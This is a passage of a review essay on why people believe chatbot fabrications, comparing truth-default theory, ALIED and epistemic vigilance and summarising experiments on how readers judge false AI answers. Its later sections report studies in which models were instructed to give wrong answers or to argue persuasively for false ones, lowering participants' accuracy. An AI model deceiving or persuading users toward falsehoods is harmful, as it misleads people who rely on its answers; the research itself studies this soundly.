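Levine writes that he has never seen a lie bias in his own data, even among people he had made suspicious. Street accepts that suspicion sometimes weakens truth bias without reversing it, and suggests that people combine their suspicion with their knowledge that most speakers are honest. He acknowledges that ALIED doesn't explain how they combine the two.

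Another difficulty for ALIED is the experiment in which judges who knew the speakers' incentives were correct 97% of the time, but only 76% of the time when they could also see the speakers. If people preferred the best evidence, they would have ignored the speakers' behaviour. Street replies that 76% is still high and that his theory makes no claim about how people choose between several clues to the same statement. On that reading the result doesn't contradict ALIED, but the theory can't explain one of the most common ways people go wrong.

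Street's main criticism of truth-default theory is that it describes findings better than it predicts them. Since the list of triggers is open, anything that causes doubt can count as a trigger after the fact. The criticism applies less to the five triggers the theory names, because researchers can add or remove a motive, a contradiction or a warning and see whether people's doubts change.

Epistemic vigilance gives automatic trust a smaller role than truth-default theory does. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from accidental and intentional misinformation. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, has since developed the idea further. On this account, people believe most of what they hear because these mechanisms have detected little reason to doubt it.

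Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, also disagrees with Levine about what comes first. Levine argues that people can safely trust others because most speakers are honest, whereas Sperber argues that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. They may both be partly right, since Levine also thinks the prospect of punishment keeps people honest.

### Observations that could separate the theories

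Sánchez and colleagues point out that truth-default theory and ALIED often predict the same behaviour for different reasons. Counting how often people believe true and false statements is therefore not enough to decide between the theories.

Street proposes a test that changes how much lying people expect. If they expect most speakers to lie, ALIED predicts that their accuracy will rise with the share of lies, because more of their "false" guesses will be correct. If people had a fixed tendency to believe, their accuracy would fall instead. Levine could reply that telling people to expect lies is itself a trigger for suspicion, so the test is better at ruling out a fixed default than at refuting his theory.

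Measuring effort might separate these theories more clearly. Levine writes that doubt requires "activation and cognitive effort". If people who expect lies can reject a statement as quickly and easily as other people accept one, that would count against him and even more against Gilbert. The experiments Street cites seem to show this, but they all had people judge statements, so they can't show what happens when someone reads a message without judging it.

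Epistemic vigilance is harder to test against truth-default theory. Clare's participants rarely mentioned deception, as Levine would predict, but vigilance may operate without people noticing it. Researchers could look for indirect signs, such as readers slowing down at an implausible claim that they later say they never doubted. They couldn't ask readers whether the claim was true, because the question would end the truth-default state.

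An experiment could also test what happens after a user catches a chatbot's error. Truth-default theory predicts that, without further triggers, the user will return to believing the chatbot. ALIED predicts a lasting drop in trust if the error has changed what the user expects of the chatbot's answers. The experiment would have to run long enough for the initial suspicion to fade, and the chatbot's later errors would have to be impossible for users to notice, since each discovery would be another trigger.

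The theories suggest different remedies. If Street is right, people could adjust their trust to match an accurate error rate, and would benefit from being able to suspend judgement. Levine's theory supports using triggers for doubt about particular answers, followed by fact-checking. Gilbert's view suggests that people mainly need time to reconsider. But all three broadly predict that a user who knows nothing about the subject and has no reason for doubt will believe a plausible figure.

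### How the triggers apply to a chatbot

An AI fabrication usually counts as honest under truth-default theory, which defines a message as deceptive only if the sender intends to mislead, knows that the message is misleading or has some purpose in misleading.

The theory still applies to readers, because someone who never wonders whether a statement is true won't wonder whether its source meant to mislead either. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, applies the theory to AI and algorithmic fact-checking himself, beginning with students who used hallucinated references. He argues that people don't consider whether information is true unless something triggers them to, and that this makes them vulnerable to misinformation. The missing intent matters more for the triggers, because several of them depend on human liars having something to gain or hide.

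**Motive.** People consider motives when judging whether to believe someone. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, participants believed almost all confessions but doubted denials more often, since guilty people have a reason to deny what they did, while few people have a reason to confess falsely. A chatbot has no evident reason to give 28.0 rather than 24.8, so the theory predicts that users will doubt it less than they would a coke merchant.

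Users might still suspect the company that runs a chatbot, for instance when the chatbot recommends one of the company's products. But models tend to fabricate on subjects that their training text says little about, and the company often has no stake in those subjects. Suspicion about motives would then lead users to check the wrong answers. Sperber and colleagues regard other people's interests and honesty as a bigger problem for listeners than their competence. With a chatbot, competence is mostly the bigger problem, so vigilance that is good at detecting selfish motives may be of little use.

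**Demeanour.** A chatbot answering in text has no face or voice, but its writing can still seem confident or friendly. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, calls such overall impressions demeanour and distinguishes them from single, countable cues. He argues that demeanour misleads people because some liars seem sincere and some honest people seem evasive. He attributes the slightly above-chance accuracy in experiments to a few people who lie very badly.

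A chatbot that always sounds confident gives no such cue. People who judged it by its tone would believe all its answers. In an experiment where half the answers were false, they would score 50%, slightly below the 54% for human lies. If a model's expressed uncertainty tracked its errors closely enough, it would give readers a useful trigger for suspicion.

ten Brinke and colleagues make a different prediction about when suspicion surfaces. In their "tipping point" framework, people become aware of a lie they have noticed unconsciously once the cost of being deceived exceeds the cost of showing distrust. Since doubting a chatbot offends nobody, even a small risk should be enough to make users aware of any suspicion they have.

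*Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) describes a "Fluency Trap", in which people judge where a text came from by its fluency and detail instead of by verified information about its source. The same habit could lead readers to believe false content, though who wrote a text and whether it is true are separate questions.

**Incoherence.** A contradiction can reveal an AI error just as it can reveal a lie, as in the answer about the energy of a falling object. The theory therefore predicts that users will catch more errors in long explanations and calculations than in single facts. Users can also look for contradictions by asking the same question in a new conversation. If they get 24.8 and then 28.0, at least one answer is wrong. Two identical answers are weaker evidence, because a model can repeat a mistake. Levine's research suggests that checking a statement against outside evidence is generally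 more useful than checking whether it is consistent with itself.

If the probing effect also applies to chatbots, asking one whether it is sure could leave a user more convinced by the reply but no better at telling whether the answer was true. A chatbot's apology is also not comparable to a confession. A human liar who confesses knows what really happened, whereas a chatbot may apologise for a correct answer.

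**Conflict with known facts** is a trigger whose strength depends on what the user already knows. Levine gives the example of an article reporting 36% accuracy in detecting lies. Anyone can see that 36% is poor, but he has much more reason to doubt it because he knows it is three standard deviations below the average of past studies. An engineer who works with coke might question the figure of 28.0 immediately. Most people who ask a chatbot for a fact do so because they don't know it, so this trigger is least likely to work on the questions they rely on the chatbot to answer.

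In a review of truth-default theory, Levine (2022) proposes that people accept false information more readily when it fits their own beliefs, fits those of people around them, or reaches them repeatedly. He was explaining political misinformation, but the first condition could easily apply to chatbot answers too. A user who mistakenly thinks a medicine is harmless might miss a fabrication that supports this belief and doubt a correct answer that contradicts it.

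**Third-party warnings.** A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes applies equally to right and wrong answers. According to truth-default theory, it may make users suspicious for a while, but they will go back to believing the chatbot if they find no evidence of an error. Levine's early experiments on human deception fit this expectation, as warnings reduced truth bias but didn't remove it.

A more specific warning should work much better. If a librarian says that a journal article cited by the chatbot doesn't exist, the user learns which statement to doubt and gets evidence that it is false. The theory thus predicts that someone other than the user will discover many of the fabrications, often only after the user has acted on the answer.

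### Does a chatbot deserve default belief?

Believing other people by default makes sense because most people are honest and usually know what they are talking about. Honesty is a poor guide with a chatbot, which can invent an answer without any intent to deceive. The assumption in *Automated Trust* that most information is sufficiently accurate is more relevant. Whether this is true of AI depends on the model and the question.

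Most answers from the leading models in late 2026 are right, even on the difficult expert questions in AA-Omniscience. About 4% of Gemini 4 Argon's answers are wrong, as are about one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's. When more than 55% of answers are true, people do better by believing every answer than by judging answers as well as they judge human lies, and both models are well above that point. A year earlier, only around 44% of GPT-5's answers were true, so believing every answer would have been the worse strategy.

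The difference between 4% and 20% still matters when mistakes do serious harm. On the average judge's figures, believing all of Argon's answers does less harm than judging each one by eye, unless a missed falsehood is more than about 20 times as harmful as a false alarm. For Opus 5.5, the threshold is only about three times. Both thresholds hold only if people recognise fabrications as well as they recognise human lies. If they are worse at it, judging by eye is less worthwhile and the case for checking outside evidence is stronger.

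An average error rate can also give users a false sense of security, because errors are more common on some subjects than others. Someone may get hundreds of correct answers about cooking and grammar and then ask for an obscure legal precedent. Their experience comes from much easier questions, and Street warns that an informed guess can be "wildly inaccurate" when people's beliefs about a situation don't match it. People know that a good plumber may know little about law, but a chatbot answers plumbing and legal questions in the same voice.

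The risk of being caught also does less to keep a chatbot accurate than to keep a person honest, because a user who catches a fabrication can't embarrass the model. Developers have their own reasons to reduce errors and can measure them with tests. But if Sperber is right that vigilant listeners keep speakers honest, users who never check remove some of the pressure on developers. Tests can replace part of that pressure only if they penalise wrong answers.

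*Eroding the Truth-Default* suggests that fluent AI output may be weakening the trust people normally place in written text. Its argument draws on findings that AI systems show truth bias, but those findings concern how models judge statements and don't show how readers judge models. ALIED provides a better reason to expect trust to decline, because people who often encounter false AI text should become more likely to guess that other text is false too.

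## Experiments that ask people to judge fabricated AI answers

In some experiments, participants read AI answers and rate how accurate they are. Being asked to rate accuracy is itself a trigger for doubt, so these experiments measure how well people recognise fabrications once they have a reason to doubt, but not how often they would doubt an answer in ordinary use.

### Subtle and obvious fabrications

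*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind, had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions, many about popular misconceptions. One answer was genuine, and the researchers checked it. The second, a "minor" fabrication, changed a detail or added a small twist, and the third, a "major" fabrication, made drastic changes. For example, the genuine answer about Napoleon's height gave about 5 feet 6.5 inches, slightly below average for his time. The minor fabrication put him at 5 feet 4 inches, "notably shorter" than average, and the major one put him at 7 feet 2 inches.

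Each of 419 participants rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

| Without warning / with warning | Genuine | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rating | 3.98 / 4.00 | 3.29 / 3.13 | 2.56 / 2.30 |
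| Judged inaccurate | 9% / 8% | 25% / 32% | 48% / 57% |
| Unsure | 19% / 20% | 25% / 22% | 24% / 20% |
| Judged accurate | 72% / 72% | 50% / 46% | 27% / 23% |

Without a warning, participants called 25% of one kind of false answer and 48% of the other inaccurate, but only 9% of the genuine answers. Nahar and colleagues describe the two catch rates as at or below chance. This understates how well they did, because someone guessing would call true and false answers inaccurate equally often. The participants could tell the three kinds of answer apart, but they were reluctant to call anything false.

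The warning raised the catch rate by six to nine percentage points without raising false alarms. This result is more surprising, because suspicion of other people usually raises both. The difference is probably because these participants could compare each answer with what they already knew, which people judging a stranger's lies usually can't do. The researchers caution that their participants may also have been better at judging the answers than the general public would be.

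The gain was small, however, and participants in both groups already knew they had to judge accuracy. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they liked or shared answers. Participants who saw the warning still clicked "like" on about half of the minor fabrications.

When participants were asked afterwards to choose from a list of reasons why they had judged answers to be fabrications, 71% chose unverifiable claims, 58% chose logical errors and 58% chose a lack of common sense. None of these reasons would apply to a figure of 28.0 million Btu for a ton of coal coke, which is easy to verify, logically sound and sensible.

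### Search results beside the answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a second experiment, *Catch Me if You Search*, to test whether people do better with evidence at hand. The answers came from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, and each of 560 participants rated nine of them, three of each kind. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run the search themselves, using a pre-filled query that they could change but almost never did.

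| Average rating (1–5) | Genuine | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication | The system overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

Without search results, participants rated minor fabrications only 0.32 points below genuine answers. When they searched for themselves, the gap more than doubled to 0.74. The search results included at least one correct answer for about nine in ten questions, so participants could make a correspondence check by comparing the AI's answer with a correct one.

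Both kinds of search lowered ratings of fabrications by similar amounts, but only participants who searched for themselves gave genuine answers higher ratings. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence an AI system offers in support of its own answer, but not evidence that contradicts the answer.

Participants without search results also rated these fabrications as more believable than participants in the 2024 experiment had rated GPT-3.5's (3.66 against 3.29 for minor fabrications). Genuine answers scored the same in both experiments. Newer models may write more convincing falsehoods on request, but the researchers had also changed their instructions to the models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

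Minor fabrications still scored above the midpoint of 3, even though the correct answer was usually on the screen, partly because of the rating scale. The researchers had told the models to change "some minor but important information" in a correct answer and leave the rest believable. A participant who noticed that Napoleon's height was off by two and a half inches could reasonably give the answer a 3 or even a 4. Average ratings, and the catch rates that researchers derive from them, therefore miss some of the errors that people noticed.

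Other participants were probably deceived. A page about Napoleon confirms most of the false answer, and the reader has to compare one number to find the mistake. The false answer also fits the popular belief that he was very short. Search results can mislead too, since about 9% of the individual results contained a wrong answer and only about 65% contained a correct one.

Participants seem to have sensed that minor fabrications were hard to judge. Without search results, they were least confident in their ratings of minor fabrications (3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for major ones and 3.91 for genuine answers). People who enjoy demanding thinking were more confident throughout and rated major fabrications lower than others did, but they were no better at judging minor ones.

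Search also lowered participants' opinion of the system, from 3.55 to about 3.3. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants discovering its errors, and partly to the extra effort of reading the results. Six of the nine answers were false, so the lower opinion was better informed. The score of 3.55 without search is more worrying, because it is fairly favourable for such an inaccurate system. In ordinary use, most checks would confirm the answer, so searching might improve people's opinion of a chatbot.

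### Refusals and confidence labels

Newer models can also decline to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants rated genuine and fabricated answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of them also received some refusals. They again rated fabrications as less accurate than genuine answers, but were more satisfied with fabrications than with refusals. People who doubt an answer may therefore still prefer it to no answer.

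Participants with a strong need for closure, who want definite answers and dislike ambiguity, were worse at telling fabrications from genuine answers. They also thought less of systems that refused to answer, even though those systems could best protect them if the refusals came at the right moments.

Participants didn't rate a system's answers as more accurate when it refused to answer other questions. They were right not to in this experiment, because the systems that refused also gave fabricated answers.

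A model could indicate how confident it is in its answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people correct or incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answers came with confidence labels or percentages, sources, or no indicator. The indicators had a small effect on how people saw the chatbot, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

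Part of the problem may be that people disagree about what a confidence score means. In Warren and colleagues' interviews before the experiment, some people took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A high score on a fabrication could therefore discourage users from making the check that would expose it.

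Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. The same trade-off is familiar from lie detection, but the general warning in the 2024 experiment avoided it.

### Readers who have just seen the evidence

People do much better when the evidence is simple and fresh in their minds. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (Zhu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 27 participants looked at a photograph for six seconds, read a sentence about it one word at a time, and said whether the two matched. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can describe images, had written the 120 sentences, one true and one false for each of 60 photographs. The false sentences were chosen from mistakes the model had made without being asked to, such as getting an object, the number of things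 or a spatial relation wrong.

On average, participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They could check each word against evidence they remembered. Blair's judges had a similar advantage when they knew the context of a possible lie, and they reached 75% accuracy. Participants in this experiment also saw each photograph twice.

Participants recognised between 86% and 91% of the errors, depending on the type. These figures appear to cover only the false sentences. If so, participants got about 80% of the true sentences right and leaned slightly towards disbelief, the opposite of the truth bias that people show when they judge lies.

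Meanwhile, the researchers recorded participants' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. They compared responses to three groups of words: errors that participants caught, errors they missed, and words in true sentences. Caught errors produced stronger responses than words in true sentences at several stages, beginning within about a tenth of a second and continuing for most of a second. The researchers could not distinguish responses to missed errors from responses to words in true sentences.

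Classification software gave the same result. When the researchers trained it on the same person's recordings, it separated caught errors from true words with scores of 0.91 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For missed errors, it scored 0.49 to 0.53.

Ten Brinke and colleagues proposed that people notice lies unconsciously even when they fail to report them. If that were also true of AI errors, missed errors should leave some trace. Zhu and colleagues think the N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that doesn't fit its context, may show such a trace, because it didn't differ significantly between caught and missed errors. But it didn't differ significantly between missed errors and true words either, so this is weak evidence for unconscious detection.

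Each participant probably missed only about seven errors, so the researchers had enough data to rule out medium or large effects but not a small trace.

The missing response also doesn't explain why people missed the errors, since the stronger response may result from noticing a mismatch. Someone who never took in how many chairs were in a photograph has no memory that contradicts "three chairs", and reading the sentence more suspiciously would not help.

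### Medical answers and expert readers

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no equivalent of the photograph. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation with errors the model made on its own. GPT-3, now a very old model, answered 150 questions that patients had posted on an online health platform. Four physicians rated the answers, and the researchers classed 44% of them as low accuracy based on those ratings.

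Ninety-six non-experts judged ten answers each without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers, and 81% of the doctors' answers. Participants were about as willing to follow low-accuracy AI advice (3.85 out of 5) as high-accuracy AI advice (4.00).

One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer sounds cautious and reasonable, so a reader without medical training has little reason to reject it.

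The study may understate how well its readers judged accuracy, for two reasons. An answer could count as low accuracy if most of the physicians rated its accuracy only as "maybe", so some of these answers were debatable or incomplete rather than plainly false. The physicians also knew that AI had written the answers and may have judged them too strictly as a result. In a follow-up, three physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers, while six who didn't know found no significant difference, though the groups were tiny and consisted of different people.

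Warren and colleagues found that lay readers were more sceptical of medical answers than of answers on other topics, whichever indicator accompanied them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier study, in which readers were trusting and did not know that any of the answers came from AI. Readers can be sceptical about a topic in general without recognising which answers are wrong.

Even experts who have the source in front of them miss many errors. In a preliminary test for *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), clinicians reviewing AI summaries of medical documents found 50% of the important omissions without help. When software marked passages that the summary had probably left out, the clinicians found 60% themselves, and the marked passages brought the total to 79%.

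*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The amount of evidence people have to check probably matters more than whether the error is an omission or a false statement. Participants in the EEG experiment compared one sentence with one picture, whereas a clinician may have to compare a page of summary with a record of more than a hundred sentences.

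Some errors should be obvious even to an expert who hasn't read the record. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial AI systems for writing clinical notes included physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. A doctor who remembers that the consultation was by telephone needs no other context to catch the error.

### How the results compare with lie detection

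These experiments use different scales and different shares of false answers. To make their results roughly comparable with the 54% average for human lies, the last column below gives the accuracy participants would have reached if half of the messages had been false and everyone who was unsure had guessed. The rows for minor and major fabrications use the figures from the condition without a warning.

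| What people judged | Falsehoods caught | False alarms | Accuracy if half are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies told by people (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | 54% |
| AI medical answers (Shekar and colleagues) | 13% | 5% | 54% |
| Minor fabrications, 2024 (Nahar and colleagues) | 25% | 9% | 60% |
| Major fabrications, 2024 (Nahar and colleagues) | 48% | 9% | 71% |
| AI image descriptions (Zhu and colleagues) | about 88% | about 20% | 84% |

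People's judgments of AI answers are therefore not always "near chance." In all three experiments by Nahar and her colleagues, participants rated fabrications below genuine answers on average. In the first, they distinguished even minor fabrications from the truth somewhat better than people distinguish lies from honest statements, but they also believed far more of what they read. They caught few minor fabrications mainly because they were so ready to believe, whereas people who judge lies miss them mostly because lies offer few good cues.

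People were more accurate in the experiments where they had more relevant evidence. Readers of medical answers mostly had none, and their 54% accuracy matches the average for detecting human lies. People judging general-knowledge answers could use what they already knew, and participants in the EEG experiment had just seen the picture. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this pattern doesn't prove that evidence made the difference, but it agrees with the finding from research on lies that context helps much more than watching the speaker.

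By this reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot how much heat a ton of coke gives off is most like the medical readers, but should do about as well as the people with the photographs if they have a reference table.

### Fabrications written to order

Most of the fabrications in the experiments by Nahar and her colleagues are unlike a model's accidental mistakes. In 2024 the researchers told GPT-3.5 that it was playing a game it would win by proving it could produce false content. Asked what colour the sun is when seen from space, GPT-3.5 gave a minor fabrication that began with "Surprisingly" and described a pale violet hue. Its major fabrication called the sun's colour "a closely guarded secret of space agencies" and then said it was neon green.

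A reader could reject both answers on tone alone. Accidental errors are rarely so sensational, so the 48% catch rate for major fabrications probably overstates how many of them people would catch. It is less clear whether the rate for minor fabrications is too high or too low. Some contain a similar giveaway, but the models were also told to keep them believable, and an accidental error may be clumsier, for instance by contradicting another sentence in the answer.

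Natural errors aren't always harder to catch, though. The experiments with the lowest and highest accuracy for AI content in the table both used mistakes that models made without being told to. Accuracy seems to depend more on whether readers had something to compare the answer with than on how the error came about.

### Too many falsehoods

In the first two experiments by Nahar and her colleagues, two-thirds of the answers were false, and in the EEG experiment half of the sentences were. Error rates outside such experiments are usually much lower and depend heavily on the task. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* reports hallucinations in 40 of 432 answers about heart failure, or 9%. In the medical summaries that Bedi and colleagues studied, between 4% and 9% of sentences had no support in the source. The rate can be higher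 for references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that 28% of the 300 references GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 supplied on intensive care for brain conditions did not exist.

A high share of falsehoods can change how participants judge answers. Someone who has just read about a seven-foot Napoleon and a neon green sun has good reason to distrust the next answer. But the absurd answers could also make the subtly false ones look sensible by comparison. Because every participant saw both kinds, the experiments can't separate these effects.

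The base rate also affects how often a rejection is justified. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain minor fabrications, and people judge them as unwarned participants did in 2024. They would catch two or three of the fabrications and reject about eight correct answers, so only about one rejection in four would be justified. That is still twice the rate for human lies, where about one rejection in eight would be justified at the same base rate.

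Fatigue could lower the catch rate further. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants judged whether news articles were legitimate and whether a person or a machine had written them. Their accuracy declined after about 30 articles, but participants averaged about two judgements each, so very few can have reached that point. Still, most experiments on fabricated answers stop after 9 to 18 answers, well before someone who works with a chatbot all day would tire of checking.

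## Experiments on people who use AI answers without being asked to check them

Most people use a chatbot to finish a task, such as a form, an essay or a cost estimate, and nobody asks them to rate the accuracy of its answers. Several research teams have built experiments around this situation. Participants solve puzzles or answer quiz questions with help from an AI system, and the researchers know when the help is wrong. Participants can finish the session without ever considering whether the AI is right, which is what truth-default theory predicts most people will do.

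These experiments don't perfectly imitate everyday use, because people in a study may expect a trick, and asking how confident they are can prompt second thoughts. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the Wharton School, argues that participants should be free to decide whether and when to consult a live chatbot, as Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*. Showing them a ready-made "AI answer" takes away that choice.

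### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three studies with a total of 1,372 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant got seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

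Participants could open a chat window beside each puzzle and ask GPT-4o anything. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer on about half the trials and the obvious wrong answer on the rest, with a short justification each time.

In Study 1, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Both figures include puzzles on which they didn't consult it. People with access were more confident in their answers overall (77% against 65%), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

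The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because many would have given the obvious wrong answer anyway. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, about 80% copied its answer, so at most about 20% can have solved the puzzle. If they were otherwise as good at puzzles as the people working alone, the chatbot led them to miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved in roughly a quarter of these cases. In most of the others, it probably confirmed a mistake they were about to make.

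Participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its correct ones, so they correctly accepted or rejected about 56% of its answers. This is close to people's 54% average accuracy at judging whether someone is lying, even though the puzzle contained everything needed to check the answer.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Study 2, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In Study 3, 450 people had access to it. About half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether they were right. In both studies, everyone also solved one puzzle without the chatbot, which provides the comparison in the first column below.

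| Group | Solved alone | Solved with chatbot available | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 46% | about 51% | 93% | 80% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 47% | 52% | 80% | 75% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 33% | 39% | 67% | 72% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% | 88% | 80% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64% | 63% | 92% | 58% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles with or without the chatbot. Even with unlimited time, people hardly distinguished the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones, and the limit had no reliable effect on how well they did so. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong.

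Payment and feedback helped more. Participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, and also followed slightly more of the correct ones. They got better at telling the two apart, whereas people warned about lies often just become more suspicious of everything.

However, payment and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone, and compared with that higher baseline, a wrong chatbot did at least as much damage. Paid participants solved 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, about 19 percentage points less than when they worked alone. Unpaid participants lost about 12 points. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle alone, but there is no sign in it that payment and feedback made a wrong answer less harmful. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Gideon Nave describes a good AI system as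 one that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong, and the chatbot in this experiment fell far short of the second requirement.

The study also can't separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback. A participant who copies the chatbot's answer and then reads "incorrect" learns that the chatbot makes mistakes, which is a clear trigger for doubt. Outside the study, chatbot users rarely find out about errors so quickly.

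In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle. On average, they were equally confident whether the chatbot had given them a correct or a wrong answer, though the answers they felt surer about were somewhat more likely to be right.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers in Studies 1 and 2 and in the combined data. Those who did better on a short reasoning test resisted wrong answers more often in Study 1 and in the combined data, but not reliably in Study 2. In Study 1, people who enjoy demanding thinking consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. These are all correlations and could have other explanations. For example, someone who often gets good results from AI may both trust it more and check it less.

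### Fabricated film details and "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was instructed to make reasoning errors, whereas most fabrications are accidental and concern facts. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used a model's own mistakes. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could consult a model, Step 3.5 Flash, and could also answer that they didn't know. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model almost always invented a wrong answer.

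In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. Among participants who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants who weren't paid for accuracy rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

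Participants in some groups earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. In the first experiment with payments, people with AI still declined only 2% of the questions and got 17% right. That works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

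Money had some effect. People asked the AI for help on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they got more answers right. In the next experiment, every question came with a reminder of the payment rule. The share of questions that people with AI declined rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among paid participants without AI.

In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results. Among unpaid participants, the share of correct answers fell from 27% without AI to 7% with it. Participants were randomly assigned to the two groups, so about as many in each should have been able to answer correctly. The group shown the AI's answer therefore gave roughly three-quarters fewer correct answers than it would have given alone.

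This result is surprising under truth-default theory, which counts a conflict with known facts as a trigger for doubt. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses or faint memories, which are easy to give up. Others may have been lost because people read the AI's answer before trying to remember the film, so they never noticed a conflict. Researchers could separate these explanations by having participants write down their own answer before they see the AI's.

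People usually treat human advice differently. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a review that found people typically move only about a third of the way from their own view towards an adviser's. But in many of those experiments, people had committed to an estimate before they received the advice, which may partly explain the contrast.

### Models told to mislead

In three other projects, researchers instructed models to argue for false claims. These falsehoods had a purpose, so they resemble lies more than accidental fabrications do.

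*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with human deceivers. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. As they answered, they chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the correct answer or the wrong one.

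| Quiz takers' accuracy | Persuader argued for the correct answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude's deception lowered scores by about 15 percentage points from that baseline, and human deception lowered them by about 8. When a second model, DeepSeek v3, argued for wrong answers, it lowered scores by 17.5 points on a partly different set of questions.

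The instructions mildly warned quiz takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful". Liu and colleagues counted a quiz taker as having recognised wrong advice if they remained at least 80% confident in the correct answer while the model argued against it. They did not ask quiz takers directly whether they had noticed any deception. After recognising wrong advice from Claude by this measure, quiz takers went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The rate for human persuaders did not change significantly. One explanation is that people hold a mistake against a machine more than against a person. Well-informed quiz takers may also have recognised wrong advice more often and needed less help in the first place.

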